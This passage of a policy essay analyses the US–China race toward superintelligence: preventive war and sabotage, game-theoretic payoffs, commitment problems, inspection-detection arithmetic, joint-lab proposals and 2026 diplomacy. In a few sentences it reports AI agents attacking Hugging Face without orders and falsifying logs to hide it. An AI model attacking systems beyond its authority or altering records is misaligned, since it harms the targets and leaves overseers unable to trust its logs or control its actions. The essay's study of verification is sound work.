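Rendall and colleagues give several good reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

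Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that fear of a growing rival can lead people to consider preventive war, but they are poor evidence that it makes war likely.

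A war could also start by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that a government might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden AI there. An AI might also attack a foreign company without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that company's government might take this for deliberate sabotage.

The effect on the worst-case argument depends on how such a conflict would end. Suppose the bid in the worked example has a 20% chance of causing a war that ends the race with no winner and is as bad as an AI disaster. If the other outcomes become proportionally less likely and tyranny at home is set aside, the weight needed to justify the bid rises from 1.25 to about 2. The increase is modest because the war also stops the rival from winning. But if the rival's attack gave it the lead, and shifted ten percentage points of probability from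 the state's own dominance to rival lock-in, the bid would no longer reduce the chance of rival lock-in.

Both sides could use sabotage. If it works, a state that fears its rival can stop the rival's project without starting its own, so the argument for racing is much weaker. If it doesn't work, the state has less to fear from a preventive attack but fewer ways to stop its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Better defences against hacking could also leave missiles as the only effective weapon. They can't say whether threats of sabotage or an open race would be more likely to lead to nuclear war.

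### A rival that races regardless

The defenders can still reply that one state's restraint won't stop a determined rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think no state is ever in that position, because its own choice affects its rival's. A state that races may convince its rival that holding back is too dangerous.

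Their numbers show how much depends on this claim. After allowing for the dangers of racing, they give each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. But with these payoffs racing is still never worse, and it is better if the rival races. Restraint is better only if it makes the rival less likely to race or brings another benefit, and they argue that it does both. They intend the numbers mainly as a ranking. If the numbers are taken literally and racing would make the rival certain to race, restraint is better when it lowers that chance below two-thirds.

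Evidence about China's intentions is limited. Brakel (2024), in *Panda vs. Eagle*, accepts that cooperation would be foolish if China was going to race ahead regardless. He noted that a leading AI scientist and the science minister were resisting restraint. But he also noted that President Xi had praised Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who had warned about reckless AI development. Two years later, Rendall and colleagues still find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. A government racing in secret might look much the same, so this will not greatly reassure a state that badly fears its rival.

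Katzke and Futerman think states need less reassurance than this suggests. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even imperfect verification could be enough.

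That result depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Suppose fear of permanent tyranny lowers the value of holding back alone from 0 to −90. The value of a race also falls, from 1 to −20, because the rival might win. The state should then hold back only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too.

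## Whether a settlement can be made safe enough

Few governments will ever be 90% sure that a rival is holding back. A settlement could reduce the need for such confidence by letting each side check on the other and by making cheating less rewarding. In the worked example, the case for racing held only if a settlement had more than a 10% chance of ending in rival lock-in, so it matters how far good terms could lower that risk.

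A settlement can end in a rival's permanent rule if the rival builds AGI in secret, if the settlement's limits slowly stop working, or if the rival grows strong enough to break them openly. The first danger is obvious, and so is the response, which is to use inspectors.

An agreement can erode even if nobody cheats. Suppose it caps the computing power used to train any AI system, and researchers halve the computing power needed for a given result every year. After five years, the cap would permit systems that would have required 32 times the cap when the two sides signed. Exemptions for medical or commercial research could also erode the limits, and no single exemption would seem worth ending the agreement over.

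Inspectors also can't do much when a state reneges openly. A state that pulls ahead by permitted means, such as building more robot factories, can announce that it is leaving the settlement.

### Promises a stronger state won't keep

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a growing power can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Fearon described this problem in 1995 as a cause of war, and Robert Powell showed in 2006 that it depends heavily on large, rapid shifts in power.

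In a simple example, two states are dividing something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is weakening, so its chance of winning a war will fall from 70% this year to 30% next year.

- If it fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130.
- If it keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 this year. Next year its rival need offer only 20, because fighting then would bring 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. The total is 120.

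The weakening state attacks even if its rival offers it everything this year. An agreement giving it 70 in each of the two years would leave both sides 10 better off than war, but the rival would have no reason to honour it next year. If the weakening state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could get up to 140 from peace over the two years, and a deal would be possible. In this example, no deal is possible once that chance falls below 40%.

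AGI could shift power faster than ordinary economic growth does, which makes the problem worse. The leading state also has trouble making promises its rival will believe. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a technology race in which each new discovery might harm everyone. In their model, a leader can't pay a laggard to stay out of the race. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer race effectively, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

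### When defence looks like attack

Even states that intend to keep their promises can frighten each other. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, a step one state takes to protect itself makes another less safe, or at least appears to. Burying a data centre protects it from sabotage, but would also protect a bid for dominance. One government may want a lead so that it can pause for safety research, but its rival sees a lead that could be used for conquest.

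American limits on chip sales are a current example, and the American and Chinese sides may both mean what they say. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as claiming that American proposals to slow AI development while keeping such limits aim to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

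Inspection can ease the dilemma by showing what a buried data centre is for. But inspectors also learn where the machines are and what they can do, and a rival could use that information to plan sabotage. A state that fears sabotage may therefore refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide.

### How good the inspectors have to be

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the rival attempts a secret breakout, the settlement has to last 20 years, and inspectors stop every attempt they detect. These numbers are invented. If inspectors detect 80% of attempts, the yearly chance of a successful breakout is 1%, and the chance of at least one in 20 years is

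1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

If they detect 95%, the yearly chance falls to 0.25% and the 20-year chance to about 5%.

In the worked example, a bid for dominance carried a 10% chance of rival lock-in. If every successful breakout leads to rival lock-in, someone who cares only about avoiding that outcome should bid when the chance of detection is 80% and settle when it is 95%. The two options carry the same risk of rival lock-in when the chance of detection is about 89.5%. If the settlement carries a 5% chance of an AI disaster, as before, someone who also cares about the other outcomes should bid at 80% detection only if they give losses a weight above about 1.7, and should not bid at 95% whatever weight they use.

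These results are sensitive to the assumption that detecting an attempt is enough to stop it. If inspectors detect 95% of attempts but the other side stops only 90% of those, the 20-year risk rises from 5% to about 13.5%, and the bid is again the better choice for a government with an extreme aversion to rival lock-in. A government could know that its rival was cheating and still hesitate to impose sanctions, resume its own programme or attack a nuclear power. Money and political effort put into better inspection may be wasted if nobody has decided how to respond to the findings.

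However, a successful breakout might not lead to permanent rule. If only half of them did, the settlement with 80% detection would carry about a 9% chance of permanent rule by a rival, slightly less than the bid for dominance. With 80% detection, the chance of a breakout also stays below 10% for roughly the first ten years, so a short settlement could be safe enough if researchers used the time to learn how to control AGI. A race at the end would still bring its own risk of losing.

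The chance of detecting cheating depends partly on how long the cheating takes. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-three chance of discovering a secret project in each three-month period.

| Time needed for a breakout | Chance of detection | Chance of a successful breakout in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 56% | 36% |
| 12 months | 80% | 18% |
| 24 months | 96% | 4% |

Terms that make a breakout slower can therefore do as much good as better inspectors. For example, limits might keep both sides well short of AGI, so that a side that cheated would have further to go. But if AI speeds up AI research, a breakout will take less time, and a settlement that was safe when signed could become dangerous even if both sides kept to its terms.

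More sensitive inspection tends to produce more false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that one side tries to break the settlement. Inspectors detect 95% of attempts, but in a year without one they have a 10% chance of raising a false alarm. About two alarms in three will then be false, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years is 86%. If both sides resume racing after every alarm, the settlement will probably not last. The two governments need a way to investigate an alarm together before either responds to it.

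### What inspectors could check

No agreement yet limits AI development in both the United States and China, so nobody has measured how often violations of one are detected. Proposals differ on what inspectors should examine.

Electricity use is among the easiest things to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, one individual's plan for a deal with China, would limit how many gigawatts of data centres each country could add. The author concedes that this is coarse but expects it to cause a significant delay, because self-improving AI would need massive additional capacity. But like any other limit, a power limit would become less effective over time. If chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, replacing the old ones would give the same data centres more than five times the computing power after five years.

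Counting the chips in a country would also miss those its companies use abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. An inspection system would have to cover every country where companies use chips this way, and would need those countries' governments to cooperate.

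It is harder to check what the chips are doing, since a data centre can use them to train a new system or to run an existing one for customers. To address this, Amodei proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, so that they can examine how it trains its systems as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators.

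These evaluators could tell the American public much about American companies. They would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them, and neither government is likely to welcome evaluators chosen by the other. They could also miss a secret military project outside the companies they evaluate.

A newer problem for inspectors is that AI agents may falsify the computer records they rely on. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the American broadcaster Voice of America, cites a report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. If AI agents can do this during a safety exercise, inspectors can't safely rely on records that those agents are able to alter.

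In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology could let the US and China do this without naively trusting each other, as it did for nuclear rivals. The nuclear precedent gives reason to hope that rivals can agree to verification, but less reason to hope that it will work technically for AI, because missile launchers are much easier to count than training runs.

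The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they want the government to speed up work on verification in case an agreement becomes necessary. This suggests that the tools are not ready. The institute's full report recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

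There may be little time for such preparation. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a deal with China would begin in an emergency and use whatever tools existed, without years spent building an expert bureaucracy. If so, the first years of a settlement could look more like the 80% case than the 95% case, or worse. Verification work done before a crisis could make settling the cautious choice.

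### Terms that address the fear

Under monitored parity, the two sides hold roughly equal AI capabilities and let each other verify this. Neither then has to fear that the other is already ahead, though each may still fear that the other will suddenly pull ahead. Parity is safest when a side would gain little from a small secret advance, which is another reason to set the limits well below AGI.

Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some discoveries while the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. This deals with the commitment problem better than payments do, because what the laggard learns keeps it close enough to resume racing if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. The leader also has a commercial reason not to hide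 discoveries, since it probably can't turn them into products without revealing them.

Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped limit proliferation, and that critics think civilian assistance spread weapons technology. This concern is stronger for AI, because a discovery that improves a medical AI system may also improve a military one. The treaty also let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a settlement on AGI would have to restrain the strongest states.

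*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China develop AI together. Goldstein and Salib think disarmament has no chance because it would mean giving up powerful AI's benefits to science, medicine and the economy. Sharing AI is easier than sharing weapons was, since copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the owner with the original. But one country might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

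Under one proposal, a leading American lab would merge with a leading Chinese one, and the joint lab would get enough money and computing power to remain the best in the world. It would build one base model, and each country would get a version adapted to its own politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies.

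A joint lab would make a secret rival project less attractive, but not impossible. Either country could take what its researchers learned there and use it at home, and checking for that would again require inspectors. Even with equal access to AI, one country might be more powerful if it had far more factories where the AI could be used. The joint lab would also still be building AI that people might fail to control, though Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful than two labs in a race.

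Guarantees against interference address a different fear, that the other side will use AI to disarm or overthrow one's government. Each state could promise not to attack the other's data centres, nuclear command systems or political institutions. A much stronger state could break these promises, so they are more believable if each side keeps forces that the other can't disarm. That might require limits on AI-guided missile defence and on tracking submarines.

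These guarantees also have to be compatible with the threat of sabotage, which some people see as a deterrent to any bid for dominance. One solution would be to protect only the data centres that a state has declared and opened to inspection. Each side would then have a reason to declare its sites, and anyone running a hidden project would still risk an attack.

### The same fear on both sides

So far, the argument has taken the point of view of one state that fears its rival, but the rival can make the same argument. If each believes the other's victory could bring permanent rule by a hostile power, each has the same reason to race, whatever an outsider thinks of the two governments. A settlement therefore has to make both states less afraid.

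The figures below are invented. State A is ahead and state B is behind. Each figure is one state's estimate of the chance that the other will rule permanently.

| | A's fear of B | B's fear of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 30% |
| A keeps its lead and inspects B | 4% | 35% |
| Equal limits, weak inspection | 18% | 18% |
| Equal limits, strong inspection | 5% | 5% |

If each side cares only about avoiding the other's rule, A favors the terms that preserve its lead, but B rejects them. B would accept equal limits with weak inspection, but A would rather race. Both would accept equal limits with strong inspection.

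A might still try to force its preferred terms on B. That could be a mistake even from A's point of view, because a frightened state has more reason to cheat. If inspectors detect 90% of attempts, raising the yearly chance of an attempt from 5% to 10% increases the 20-year risk of a successful breakout from about 10% to 18%. B's fear therefore makes A less safe, which gives A a selfish reason to reduce it.

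American proposals often resemble the second row. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Alberto reports that China dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

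Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety, and Fist and colleagues expect a longer lead to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. In Stafford and Trager's model, a long lead helps only under some conditions. When early advances in AI bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. But when early advances are valuable and being first matters a lot, the two avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to make the leader bargain. Early advances in AI already look valuable, and both governments clearly care about being first, so a very long American lead might remove Washington's reason to offer China anything. The lead would be more useful if the United States gave it up in stages, in return for inspections, than if it were a permanent condition of the deal.

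A leader may also lose less than it fears by restraining itself first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. If so, moderate restraint would not close the gap as quickly as Amodei's critics might expect, and it would give Beijing some evidence about American intentions.

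### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei asked for coordination, first among companies in democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. The heads of several rival companies backed him. Alberto reports that President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

Later that month, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the U.S. statement calls AI "super intelligence". Both statements commit the two sides to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions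 a limit on AI development or a way to verify one.

Bessent suggested the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments face these dangers, so they can discuss them without settling who should lead.

The incident channel needs more work before it can help. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments must then agree on when to notify each other. Such a channel might keep either side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and it could later help them investigate false alarms under a settlement. VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official,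 who thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Stafford and Trager also find that the gap between rivals can be too small for a deal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip rules, which China had threatened to answer with countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference but added that "whoever wins SI wins". A promise to keep humans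 in command could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it would not stop either side from building AGI or using it to gain dominance.

Trump has also said he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China, which makes a joint lab unlikely for now. He has suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Such sales would resemble the sharing that Stafford and Trager describe, except that China would not have to give up any dangerous research in return.

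UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue was planned for 27 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned talks, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. Such shared rules could make an AI disaster less likely in both countries, but a government worried about a secret breakout would learn little from them, because a state attempting one would not need to release anything.
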